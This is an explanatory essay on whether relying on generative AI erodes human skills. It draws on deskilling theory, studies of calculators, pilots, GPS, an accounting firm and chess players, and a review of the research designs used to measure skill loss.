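# Does Relying on Generative AI Erode Skills? Evidence from Work and Education

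## What do deskilling and cognitive offloading mean?

Generative AI ("AI" for short) is software that produces text, code or images on request, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. More than a billion people use some form of it, according to estimates in Chalkidis and Søgaard's *Brainrot* (2026), and many of them give it work they used to do themselves, such as essays, programs, spreadsheets and reports. Two terms are common in arguments about how this affects people's abilities. Deskilling means a decline in skill, either a person's own or the skill that a job requires. Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or an AI, to reduce the mental work of a task. Everyone does this every day, and the dispute is over when it leads to deskilling and how much that matters.

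Suppose a junior analyst at a retail chain writes a monthly report on why sales rose or fell in each region. She has to choose which changes are worth explaining, pull the figures, think of possible causes, rule some of them out, and write up her findings so that a regional manager can act on them. Then the company gives her an AI that drafts the report in a minute. The drafts are good, and she sends them on with light edits.

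### Three meanings of one word

People use "deskilling" for three different things that could happen to an analyst whose company starts using AI to draft reports. She may have written the reports herself for two years before the AI arrived, and find after a year of editing drafts that she can no longer write one from scratch. She has lost a skill. She may instead have joined the company after the AI arrived and never learned to write the reports, which is a failure to acquire a skill, sometimes called "never-skilling". Or the company may redesign the job so that whoever holds it compares AI drafts with a checklist, and hire someone at lower pay to do it. The job then requires less skill, though the analyst may be as skilled as before and out of work. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, testing the analyst before and after the AI's arrival could reveal a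 loss of skill, but it could not show that the company had redesigned her job.

Current writing about AI mostly has the loss of a skill in mind. Chalkidis and Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, use the word for the withering of critical thinking through over-reliance. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences for work on deskilling and found none, though those conferences published some 18,000 papers in 2025 alone. (A keyword search misses research that goes by another name, so the neglect may be less complete than that.)

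Medicine has more specific terms for these effects. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, groups existing accounts by what goes wrong: clinicians' skills weaken because they practise less, their judgement shifts towards a machine's mistaken suggestions, or they gradually start signing off whatever the system produces. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes another possibility, "mis-skilling", in which a trainee learns an AI's error as fact.

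### Braverman and the redesigned job

The idea of a deskilled job is much older than AI. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a Marxist account of modern work, popularized it. The book's central case is the machine shop of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". In the 1880s, a machinist started from a drawing and decided for himself how to cut the metal. Taylor counted twelve variables in lathe work alone, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. He spent twenty-six years testing them and cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He then condensed the results into a kind of slide rule that gave the best combination for each step, and after that his machinists followed instructions.

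Braverman found three principles in Taylor's system of management. Management gathers workers' knowledge, keeps the planning to itself, and uses its monopoly on that knowledge to dictate each step of the work. The central idea is what Braverman called "the separation of conception from execution", in which managers work out what to do and workers do it. The motives included control and cost. Taylor wrote openly that his system would reach its full potential only when men of "smaller calibre and attainments", who were therefore cheaper, ran almost all the machines.

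Braverman held that employers divide mental work by the same rule, and the analyst's job fits the pattern. Deciding which changes in sales deserve an explanation is conception, while typing up the explanation is closer to execution. But Taylor moved the planning into an office whose staff then understood the work better than anyone. When an AI drafts the report, much of the conception moves into software, and the company may end up with nobody who does it.

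Braverman also distrusted statistics that appeared to show skill rising. The US census classed people who tended machines as "semi-skilled" and other labourers as "unskilled" solely because the first group worked with machines, so a truck driver ranked above a man who could harness and manage a team of horses. As machinery spread, the census recorded a more skilled workforce, though nobody had checked whether the work itself took more skill. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman considered it an oversimplification to say that capitalism steadily makes work simpler and more menial, although readers have often reduced his argument to that claim.

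### Bainbridge and the unpractised expert

For a person's loss of a skill, the classic argument takes up only a few pages. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing about operators in process plants, where a computer runs production and a human being stands by. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate. The operator gets the leftovers, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails.
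2. Physical skills deteriorate without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings about the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again.
3. Knowledge goes the same way. People retrieve quickly what they retrieve often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the result.
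4. Operators take over precisely when something has gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions, so at that moment they need more skill than average.

Automation thus removes routine practice but leaves people to handle the rare hard cases, so they are least prepared when they are needed most. This problem worsens as systems improve, because failures become rarer. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

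Monitoring an automated process is also difficult. People cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators must also judge whether the computer is right, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge called that "an impossible task". Some operators did not accept the arrangement, and at one plant Bainbridge knew of, they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Most operators of the day had learned the work by hand and were, in Bainbridge's phrase, "riding on their skills". Later generations would lack those skills because they had never acquired them.

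The analyst faces a less dramatic version of this problem. For eleven months, sales change for ordinary reasons and the AI's drafts are fine. In the twelfth, a change in how the shops record returns makes the figures look odd, and the AI's draft gives a fluent but wrong explanation. The company relies on the analyst to notice the error, but she has not thought hard about the figures for most of a year.

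It is unclear how far the comparison holds. Bainbridge had evidence for individual steps of the argument but no test of the whole chain, and the argument concerns plants where operators may have only minutes or seconds to act. Bainbridge also thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed, and an analyst who doubts a draft can usually spend an afternoon on it. Automation sometimes helps in a crisis, too. In one study Bainbridge cites, pilots facing an emergency reported more planning when they had an autopilot.

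### Offloading as ordinary behaviour

"Cognitive offloading" is a neutral term, unlike "deskilling," which sounds like an accusation. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting the head to make sense of a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The paper reviews research on what prompts people to offload and how offloading affects their thinking afterwards.

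The 2026 article *Get the unbalance right* brings together research finding that people offload more when a task is demanding and when they lack confidence in their own performance. They also tend to offload more than they need to, and to keep doing so once they have been allowed to. Offloading usually improves immediate results, which is why people do it. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* argues that offloading to AI can be beneficial. If AI outlines a dense article's main arguments, the reader has more attention for comparing claims and checking assumptions. An analyst would also offload well by letting AI format her tables and using the hour she saves to examine whether bad weather explains a dip in the northern figures.

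The drawbacks of cognitive offloading tend to appear later. In the pattern-copying experiments of *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021), offloading improved people's performance on the task but weakened their memory of what they had offloaded. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* calls offloading "a behavior, not an impairment" but adds that it may cause problems when it reduces the effort of taking material in, gives people an illusion of knowledge, or becomes a routine they barely monitor.

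### Why effort during practice lasts

Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn about a plant if a display presented its state so well that they never had to think. Psychologists who study memory have since gathered a good deal of evidence on similar questions, and current concerns about AI rely heavily on it. In May 2026, specialists warned in *Nature Medicine* that trainee doctors may never build clinical reasoning. The Next Web reports that they acknowledge having no direct evidence from medical training, and they argue instead from learning theory and early signs in other fields.

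The best-known finding concerns retrieval practice, which means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. In Roediger and Karpicke (2006), *Test-Enhanced Learning*, students studied prose passages, then either restudied them or wrote down whatever they could recall, without feedback. The students who restudied did better on a final test five minutes later, but those who practised recalling did better when the test came two days or a week later. Experiments of this kind give both groups the same amount of time with the material, so *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* attributes the difference to retrieval and not to extra exposure. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites a pooled analysis of 61 studies in which testing beat restudying by a decent margin, about half a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure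 of how spread out scores are). The average gain in applying the learning to new questions was 0.40 SD, though such transfer does not happen with every kind of material.

In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, Bjork and Bjork (2011) distinguish storage strength, which is how firmly a memory is connected to a person's other knowledge, from retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. Current performance reflects only retrieval strength. Practice adds little storage strength when a memory already comes to mind easily, and more when it has become harder to recall. They call conditions that slow learning but make it last "desirable difficulties". Examples include spacing out study sessions and mixing topics. In one experiment they describe, students who learned formulas for the volumes of solids in mixed order solved 63 percent of new problems a week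 later, compared with 20 percent for students who learned one type at a time. People also learn more from producing an answer than from being given it. When you look up something you could have worked out, Bjork and Bjork write, "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity".

A difficulty is desirable only if learners have the background to meet it. A new analyst who has no idea what moves retail sales will learn little from an empty page. *Feedback at Test Can Reverse the Retrieval-Effort Effect* shows that even the rule that harder retrieval is better has exceptions. These experiments mostly deal with learning passages, formulas and movements over days or weeks. It is a reasonable guess that their findings also hold for something like an analyst's judgement, which is built up over years.

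### Why a good report says little about its author

Performance during practice can be a misleading measure of learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reserves "learning" for relatively lasting changes in what someone can do, and "performance" for what an observer sees during practice or just after it. Learning can occur without showing in performance. In a 1930 experiment, rats wandered a maze for ten days without reward and seemed to be learning nothing, but when food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors quickly fell to the level of rats that had found food there all along. Conversely, people who practise one thing over and over improve fast but may keep little of what they gain.

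AI can further widen the gap between performance and skill, because the analyst's report is no longer hers alone. Assisted performance is how well she does the task with the AI available. Unassisted performance, the usual test of skill, is how well she does a comparable task without it. An analyst could produce a string of excellent assisted reports whether she has become an expert or could not write the opening paragraph herself, and she may not know which is true of her. Bjork and Bjork describe people who practised keystroke patterns one at a time, did well, and were then markedly overconfident about the next day's test. An AI makes that mistake easier, since the harm begins, according to *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, when students lose track of what they understand and what the tool supplied.

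### What generative AI can take over

Calculators and search engines raise the same issues on a smaller scale. A calculator does the sum, but its user still has to decide which sum to do and whether the answer looks right. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* that search engines take over memory and calculators take over computation, while generative AI can take over reasoning, synthesis and evaluation. The analyst can type "why did sales fall in the north?" and get back a framing of the problem, the calculations and an explanation. She can also ask the AI to assess whether the explanation is sound. In Braverman's terms, she can hand over conception as well as execution.

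People can use generative AI without delegating the task to it. Asking for a finished report is delegation, whereas explanation-seeking use means asking for hints, concepts or reasons while doing the task oneself. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* makes a similar distinction between a student who asks for a counterexample, and so keeps control of the direction and the standards, and one who requests a solution before making sense of the problem.

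Zhu and colleagues surveyed 589 students and early-career workers in three waves, asking how much they let AI do their core thinking and how much they used its output as material for their own thinking. Those who let AI do more of the thinking felt more strongly that they had ceded control to it, reported lower motivation, and rated their independent ability lower. Both ways of using AI brought similar immediate benefits, so users would have trouble telling them apart from experience. The data are self-reported and the findings are correlational. One alternative explanation is that people who already doubted their abilities relied on AI more.

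### A skill nobody needs

Losing a skill is not bad in itself. Braverman used the example of managing a horse team to show that ideas of what counts as skilled depend on the period. Country children once learned to manage horses as they grew up, but few people can do it now, and hardly anyone is worse off. If an AI reliably drafts good sales reports, the analyst's ability to write one unaided may be going the same way, and she could spend the hours it takes to maintain that ability on something more useful. Effortful practice makes memories last, but that is no reason to remember things one will never use. The case for letting the skill go also grows stronger as AI improves, because there are fewer odd months for her to catch.

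The argument that people can safely lose a skill once a machine takes over the task is weakest where one skill supports another. A truck driver can tell that the truck has broken down without knowing horses, but an analyst may need experience writing reports to see that an AI's draft is wrong. Bainbridge described monitoring a system that makes better decisions than its monitor as an impossible task. If the AI judges sales figures better than the analyst does, her check adds little, and there is not much reason to keep her in practice for it. But as long as the company holds her answerable for the report, she needs whatever ability the checking takes.

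Skills can also become less valuable while people still have them. Germenis describes doctors who learned to recognise diseases as fairly stable categories, but now work in a field that regroups patients by molecular markers and predicted risk. They can still do what they learned, but it no longer quite fits their patients, and practising it more would not help.

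## What happened to skills when earlier tools took over mental work?

Researchers have studied several earlier tools that did some of people's thinking for them, including calculators, cockpit computers, search engines and chess programs. Some of these tools left skills intact or even improved them, while others damaged them.

### Calculators in the classroom

In the mid-1970s, critics feared that pocket calculators would ruin children's arithmetic, and education researchers tested the idea many times. In the typical study, some classes used calculators in mathematics lessons, others did not, and both took tests before and after. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, a 1980 review of 34 studies, found that calculators improved computation, especially when students could also use them in the test, but did little for conceptual understanding. The computation result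 is largely about performance with a calculator, which few people had doubted would improve.

Tests taken without a calculator are more informative. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986 and found that using calculators in lessons did not harm calculating skills, whether students took the test with a calculator or with pencil and paper. The average student's basic skills improved in most grades, but sustained calculator use seemed to hold them back in fourth grade (ages nine to ten). *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) pooled 53 studies using Hembree's approach, and Ellington published a version with 54 studies in 2003. Skills improved when students used calculators in both lessons and tests. When they used them in lessons but not in tests, the results were mixed but showed no harm.

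This record is reassuring, but the children in these studies used calculators alongside ordinary mathematics lessons. Hembree and Dessart's conclusion therefore provides little evidence about children who get a calculator instead of learning to multiply.

### Pilots who stopped navigating

Airline pilots are closer to Bainbridge's unpractised expert, who watches a machine for years and then has to take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator and turned off the automation in stages. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, most of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the plane's position and steers it from one waypoint to the next.

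The pilots' hand-flying held up well. Only two of the sixteen ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which control inputs to make) switched off, yet during the approach to the airport the group kept to almost every assigned speed and altitude. Bainbridge had expected manual skills to deteriorate without use, but these pilots' skills had declined only slightly.

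Navigation was much worse. None of the pilots practised navigating without the computer. They could still operate the older radio equipment, so they had not forgotten the procedures, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot must break off a landing, six failed to fly the correct heading afterwards, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

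The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced failures. When the altimeter lagged, all sixteen pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only eleven checked it against the other cockpit altimeters, and twelve strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading went wrong at once, fifteen pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

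A 1971 experiment had found a similar split. After four months without flying, pilots kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and picture where the aircraft was. Casner and colleagues suspected that attention explains part of the difference between pilots today, since those whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. The correlation was large (0.56), but an inattentive pilot could make errors without having lost any skill. Casner and colleagues also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they inferred the decline from the thorough training the pilots remembered receiving.

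### Finding the way and looking things up

Satellite navigation relieves drivers of much the same task that the flight computer took from pilots. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) mentions numerous reports of people getting lost when the signal or guidance they rely on fails. Fewer studies have measured the effect. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested fifty regular drivers in a 2020 study and found that those with more lifetime GPS use had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Thirteen of them returned three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the interval showed a steeper decline. That sample is too small to settle the matter, but the result fits what happened to the pilots.

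The best-known claim about search engines comes from four experiments that Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published in *Science* in 2011. People remembered information less well when they expected to have access to it later, but they remembered better where to find it. In another experiment, people who had just faced hard trivia questions were slower to name the ink colour of words like "Google", which the researchers took as a sign that the questions had made people think of computers.

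The ink-colour result has not held up. A 2018 project that repeated 21 social science experiments found no significant effect for this one in either its first round or its pooled data (p = 0.26 and 0.45, according to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an atlas of replications). Sparrow objected that the repeat differed from the original, for instance by showing the same words several times. A Berlin team then revised the experiment to meet those objections. Their 2020 paper, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, reports data from 89 people that were five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

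Neither replication tested the memory results, although people often cite the 2018 failure against the "Google effect" as a whole. Psychologists at a 2018 conference did report repeated failures to find that people remember deleted information better than saved information, according to The Hechinger Report. Some later experiments found this difference, but only when participants had first seen that the computer saved reliably. In another set of experiments, people who saved one file before studying a second remembered the second one better. *Google effects on memory*, a pooled analysis by Gong and Yang (2024), found that people who already knew more were less susceptible to the effect. The effect is probably real, but it depends on conditions and amounts to forgetting particular facts. None of these experiments showed that anyone's memory got worse in general.

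### An accounting firm without its software

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm in Northern Europe that lost a whole area of competence, interviewing 16 people in 25 sessions. In 2008 the firm, which had nearly 1,000 employees, adopted a program to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The work is difficult because depreciation follows different rules in a company's accounts than it does for tax. The program handled both sets of rules, produced finished tax reports, and kept up with changes in the law.

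The program was also almost always right, so the accountants stopped checking it. They submitted its reports unexamined, though they were legally responsible for them. The program could explain its calculations, but they rarely looked at the explanations. "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself", one accountant said. The same accountant recalled often tuning out during training sessions, although the firm had appointed one person to keep everyone's knowledge current.

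In 2015 managers replaced the program with a company-wide system that lacked these functions. The designated expert left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, because the staff had not known that the old program did this automatically. The firm had to call in the software vendor's consultants.

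One accountant with fifteen years at the firm had long handled these assets but now felt unsure how to, which is a loss of skill. Two others had joined at about the time the program arrived and had never learned the finer points. All three reconstructed the old program's logic from its spreadsheets, studied tax law and attended courses that were now compulsory, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

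The evidence is people's recollections, with no test of skill before or after, and the researchers pursued this firm because the problem had already come to light. But the faulty balance sheets were real. It is less clear that adopting the program was a mistake, since it gave the firm seven years of fast, accurate work and the trouble began when managers removed it. Rinta-Kahila (2024) notes that the accounting manager still thought the software highly beneficial and blamed complacency.

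### Chess players with a tireless opponent

Chess computers improved players' skills. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, measured this effect using a difference in access caused by the Cold War. Players in Western Europe could buy the machines from 1977, while players in the Soviet Union had practically no access until 1989. They followed over 20,000 players through more than 500,000 tournament games.

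Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about eleven points on the Elo scale, where a novice has around 800 points and the world champion close to 2,900. That made a player rated 2,000 about three percent more likely to beat an opponent who had been their equal. Players in the two regions had developed similarly before 1977. The West then pulled ahead, and the difference disappeared after 1989, as one would expect if the machines were responsible. The estimate covers everyone who could have bought a computer, including those who didn't, so the effect on actual users was probably larger.

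The computers mostly helped players who were weaker than the best machine on sale, and they helped more in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were hard to find. There was a cost. Players with access to computers were less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunders, apparently because machines seldom blunder. Still, the gains showed up in tournaments, where players had no computer to consult, so these were retained gains. (A program that offers tips during practice, as in a 2025 chess-training trial, is a different kind of partner.)

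Top experts can also learn from a machine. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 moves by professional Go players before and after the release of a program that played better than any of them. The players' moves improved after the release, most of all early in the game. They also became more like the program's suggestions, so part of the gain may come from memorised openings.

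### When tools did harm

People can lose skills to a tool even after learning them well. All sixteen pilots had received considerable training in navigating by radio, and the senior accountant had years of experience. The calculator studies give some support to the idea that a tool is safe once people have learned the basics, since the harm appeared in fourth grade. Early training seems to protect manual skills for a long time, but it protects judgement much less.

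The cases differ more clearly in whether people kept practicing. Schoolchildren went on doing sums, and chess players who bought a computer played more chess. The pilots and accountants largely stopped practicing, even though the pilots' job included overseeing the flight computer and the accounting program could display its reasoning. Having the chance to follow along was not enough to make them do it, and managers who rely on staff "staying engaged" with a good tool would probably see the same.

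Experiments on saving files suggest that people stay alert when a tool often fails. If a tool never fails, losing the skill does little harm. The accounting firm had the worst combination, because its program was so dependable that nobody watched it, and then it was suddenly gone. The harm also depends on whether anybody still needs the skill. People who only drive automatics rarely suffer from being unable to change gears by hand, but the accountants had to answer to the tax agency with or without the software.

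### "People said this about calculators too"

The calculator is a fair counterexample to the claim that a machine able to do a task must destroy the human ability to do it. People confidently predicted this in the 1970s, and dozens of studies failed to support the prediction. But pilots and accountants are less reassuring precedents, and an office worker who lets AI draft reports all day is more like them than like a child in a mathematics lesson.

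Even for schools, the comparison has limits. Calculators worked well when teachers kept up ordinary lessons, which was fairly easy because pupils still had to decide which sum to do. Generative AI can take the problem as written and return the full solution with its working, and pupils can use it at home, where no teacher sees. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, draws the same contrast with chess. A chess computer replaced the opponent and left the player's own training alone, whereas a coding assistant can give a working program to someone who does not understand how it works.

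Another difference is that calculators do the sums they are given correctly, while AI output can look polished and authoritative even when it is wrong, as Richard Smith and Arafat Kabir of Johns Hopkins University point out in an opinion piece for Work Shift. (They also write that calculators eroded mental arithmetic when children got them too early, but they name no study for it.) This difference will shrink as AI gets more accurate. That is not entirely reassuring, because the accounting firm's staff stopped looking once they trusted the program.

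People can also use AI much as chess players used their machines, as an opponent or critic that leaves the work to the learner. But nothing forces them to use it that way. Tournament players had to play without the computer, and their ratings fell if they could not do so well. Most office work and a good deal of homework do not test what people can do without AI.

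## How do researchers measure whether AI has cost someone a skill?

Researchers have to test people without AI, because good work done with AI is poor evidence of a person's own skill. They also need a comparison group, because a low score could mean that someone has lost a skill or never had it.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm randomly splits its new trainees into two groups and tests them on the first day, when both groups average 60 out of 100. One group practises with AI for a month, while the control group practises the same tasks without it. A few weeks later, everyone takes an equally hard test without AI. The standard deviation of the scores is 16 points.

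| Invented average scores | First test | During practice | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 60 | 85 | 64 |
| Control group | 60 | 70 | 68 |

During practice, AI raised the trainees' output by 15 points (85 against 70), but a manager who saw only that work would not know that they had learned less. On the later test, the AI group had improved by 4 points since the first day and the control group by 8, so the AI group learned 4 points less than it would have without AI, or 0.25 SD (4 divided by 16).

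These trainees learned less than the control group, but they did not lose skill compared with their own past. AI would have eroded a skill they already had only if their average had dropped below their starting average of 60. Most of the fall from 85 to 64 came from removing the AI's help, though it is easy to mistake for lost skill.

### Six designs, from weakest to strongest

The easiest method is to ask people. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Surveys like this can show how people use AI and what the work feels like, but they cannot establish that anyone lost a skill. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) infers "skills erosion" from people's reported confidence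 in three rounds of a survey, but their confidence may drop simply because they now compare themselves with a capable machine.

People also misjudge what AI does for them. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked students who had studied without AI how much it would have raised their test scores. They guessed 25.5 percentage points on average, but the measured effect was 3.9. Students who had been allowed to use AI came close, guessing 3.0.

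A correlational study checks whether heavier users have weaker skills. In a survey of 666 people that Riva and colleagues also review, frequent AI users had lower critical-thinking scores and did more cognitive offloading. Because the survey measured people only once, it can't show whether AI weakened their thinking or whether people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

Yao has a much better measure of skill, linking competitive programmers' practice records over several years to their results where AI is banned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that programmers who relied on AI in practice gained less skill if they used it as a substitute for their own work, but not if they used it as a complement. But the programmers chose how to practise, and those who were losing interest may have been the first to delegate work to AI.

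Before-and-after comparisons can show whether a decline in performance followed the introduction of AI. For instance, doctors found fewer growths in unassisted colonoscopies after their clinics introduced AI detection, though other things at the clinics may have changed too. Researchers can address much of this problem by adding a comparison that AI should not have affected.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, did this with ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste its word problems into a chatbot, but for its graph problems they have to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. On placement tests a similar but smaller fall appeared when nobody was supervising, and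 it vanished when somebody was. The odds of answering a word problem correctly on supervised tests of retention also fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. (That is less than it sounds. Someone who would have got 60 percent right would now get about 53 percent.)

This is strong evidence for a study without random assignment, but the records do not show who used AI. The study times and the test answers also come from separate datasets, so the students who rushed were probably the ones who forgot, but the data can't confirm it. The retention result is based on 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent.

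A randomised trial assigns people to use AI or work without it by chance, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave about half of 667 online participants an AI for eleven fraction problems. They then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 71 percent of these and the control group 77 percent, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

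AI access very likely caused that difference, but the session took only about fifteen minutes. Riva and colleagues note that a drop straight after losing the AI may partly reflect motivation or adjustment to new conditions, and those effects could be gone by the next day. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared when the AI did. Random assignment also supports causal conclusions only about differences between the assigned groups. Participants who mostly asked the AI for answers did worse afterward than those who asked for hints, but participants chose how to use the AI, so that difference is only a correlation.

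A delayed test measures what people retain after temporary effects and superficial learning have faded. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI, then tested everyone without it immediately and about a week later. They did not tell students about the second test, and only 5 percent looked anything up in between. The AI group scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher on the second.

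The immediate result is flawed because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules of the first test. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted to doing so, the AI group's lead shrank to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the delayed result doesn't have this problem, but it is less certain. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear about 7% of the time. The delay was especially informative for the few students who had AI write for them. Their first essays beat the control group's by 1.50 SD, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than the control group's.

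Even a delayed test cannot show the effects of repeated AI use if participants had only one session. Measuring those effects requires a field trial that lasts months and takes place in people's real jobs. Autor (2025) registered one in advance in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. The trial randomly assigned lawyers to receive either a specialised AI tool for their daily work or no tool. They did standard drafting tasks near the start and again three months later, and experts scored the results without knowing which lawyers had used AI.

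Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, studied 133 lawyers at 11 US firms. Drafts by lawyers with AI were better by 0.34 SD after 10 days and by 0.38 SD after 90. On a test without AI, however, the gains were mainly among senior lawyers, and juniors showed none on average. Comparing only the drafts would not have shown this difference.

Field trials are hard to run well, and only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed this one. Google also had a commercial interest in the study. Six of its researchers worked on it, and the registration lists "Google product user acquisition goals" as one reason for making the AI group twice as large as the control group. The trial also lasted only three months, which is short compared with the time it takes to become a good patent lawyer.

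The ranking is only a guide. A careful before-and-after study can provide better evidence than a sloppy randomised trial. A field trial in which participants always have the AI doesn't measure their unassisted skill, however long it runs.

### Time spent and learning per hour

AI can change how much people learn by changing how long they study or how much they learn per hour. Suppose the control trainees in the invented example gained their 8 points in 20 hours of practice. If the AI trainees finished the same tasks in 10 hours and gained 4 points, they learned just as much per hour, and the firm could use the 10 hours saved for more practice. If they took 20 hours to gain those 4 points, they learned half as much per hour, and the firm would have to change how they practise.

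The ALEKS records show that students spent less time. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long on homework as other students scored the same. This fits the idea that spending less time causes the exam losses, although students who rush may differ in other ways.

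Contractor and Reyes's own trial measured learning per hour, because both groups had the same 35 minutes and most students used all of it. To explain the result, they model a student who divides her effort between research and writing, both of which build knowledge. Using AI as a tutor makes her research more productive. If AI writes the essay, she loses what she would have learned by writing it, and she has less reason to do research, since knowing more no longer improves what she hands in.

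On average, students in the trial gained more from tutoring than they lost by delegating work. Those with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. But a student at home can stop as soon as the essay is finished, and Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that wider use of AI would raise learning overall. In many other trials, participants decide how long to spend, so the results combine the tool's effect on learning with the effect of time spent. This can make it hard to distinguish a tool that harms learning from one that only saves time.

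### Common flaws

Many studies are too small. A trial needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the hypothetical gap of 0.25 SD at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Riva and colleagues describe a trial of programmers learning a new tool that had only 52 people in total, so it could reliably detect only a gap of nearly 0.8 SD or more. It found a gap of 0.74 SD. Small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so the real gap may well be smaller. Fan cites a review of 56 studies, only 21 percent of which had the minimum statistical power.

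Unequal dropout can undo random assignment. If the weakest control trainees quit, the control group's average rises although nobody has learned more. Excluding participants can also make the groups unequal, as in Liu and colleagues' first experiment, where AI helped weak participants pass a cut-off that removed their counterparts in the control group. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, recommends estimating the effect for everyone assigned, including those who left, and reporting how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the missing scores. This matters a good deal for the study of patent lawyers, nearly a third of whom were missing at the end.

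Some control groups get better teaching than people normally do. Contractor and Reyes list trials that compared AI with active-learning classes, note-taking and human tutoring. These comparisons are useful to a school that could offer either. But if the control trainees in the invented example had a supervisor who went through their mistakes with them, the 4-point gap would mean only that AI was worse than attentive supervision, which many trainees never get.

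The final test may also measure the wrong skill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against scores that are easy to collect but do not capture the ability in question. A test without AI favours the control group, who practised without it. If the firm's staff will always have AI, the firm might learn more by giving the trainees a flawed AI draft and counting the errors they catch.

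Finally, the AI in a study is often out of date by the time people read the results. Contractor and Reyes's students used GPT-4o in spring 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced it. A stronger model is better both at teaching students and at doing their work for them, so it is hard to predict which way an old result would shift. A model can also change during a study, and *Principles and Guidelines* tells researchers to fix the version in advance.

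### Proposals for better measurement

*Principles and Guidelines* also sets a stricter p-value threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Liu and colleagues' second experiment (p = 0.019), Contractor and Reyes's immediate test (p = 0.021) and the ALEKS retention result (p = 0.037) would not meet it. Two of these results suggest harm and one suggests benefit, so the stricter threshold would weaken the evidence on both sides.

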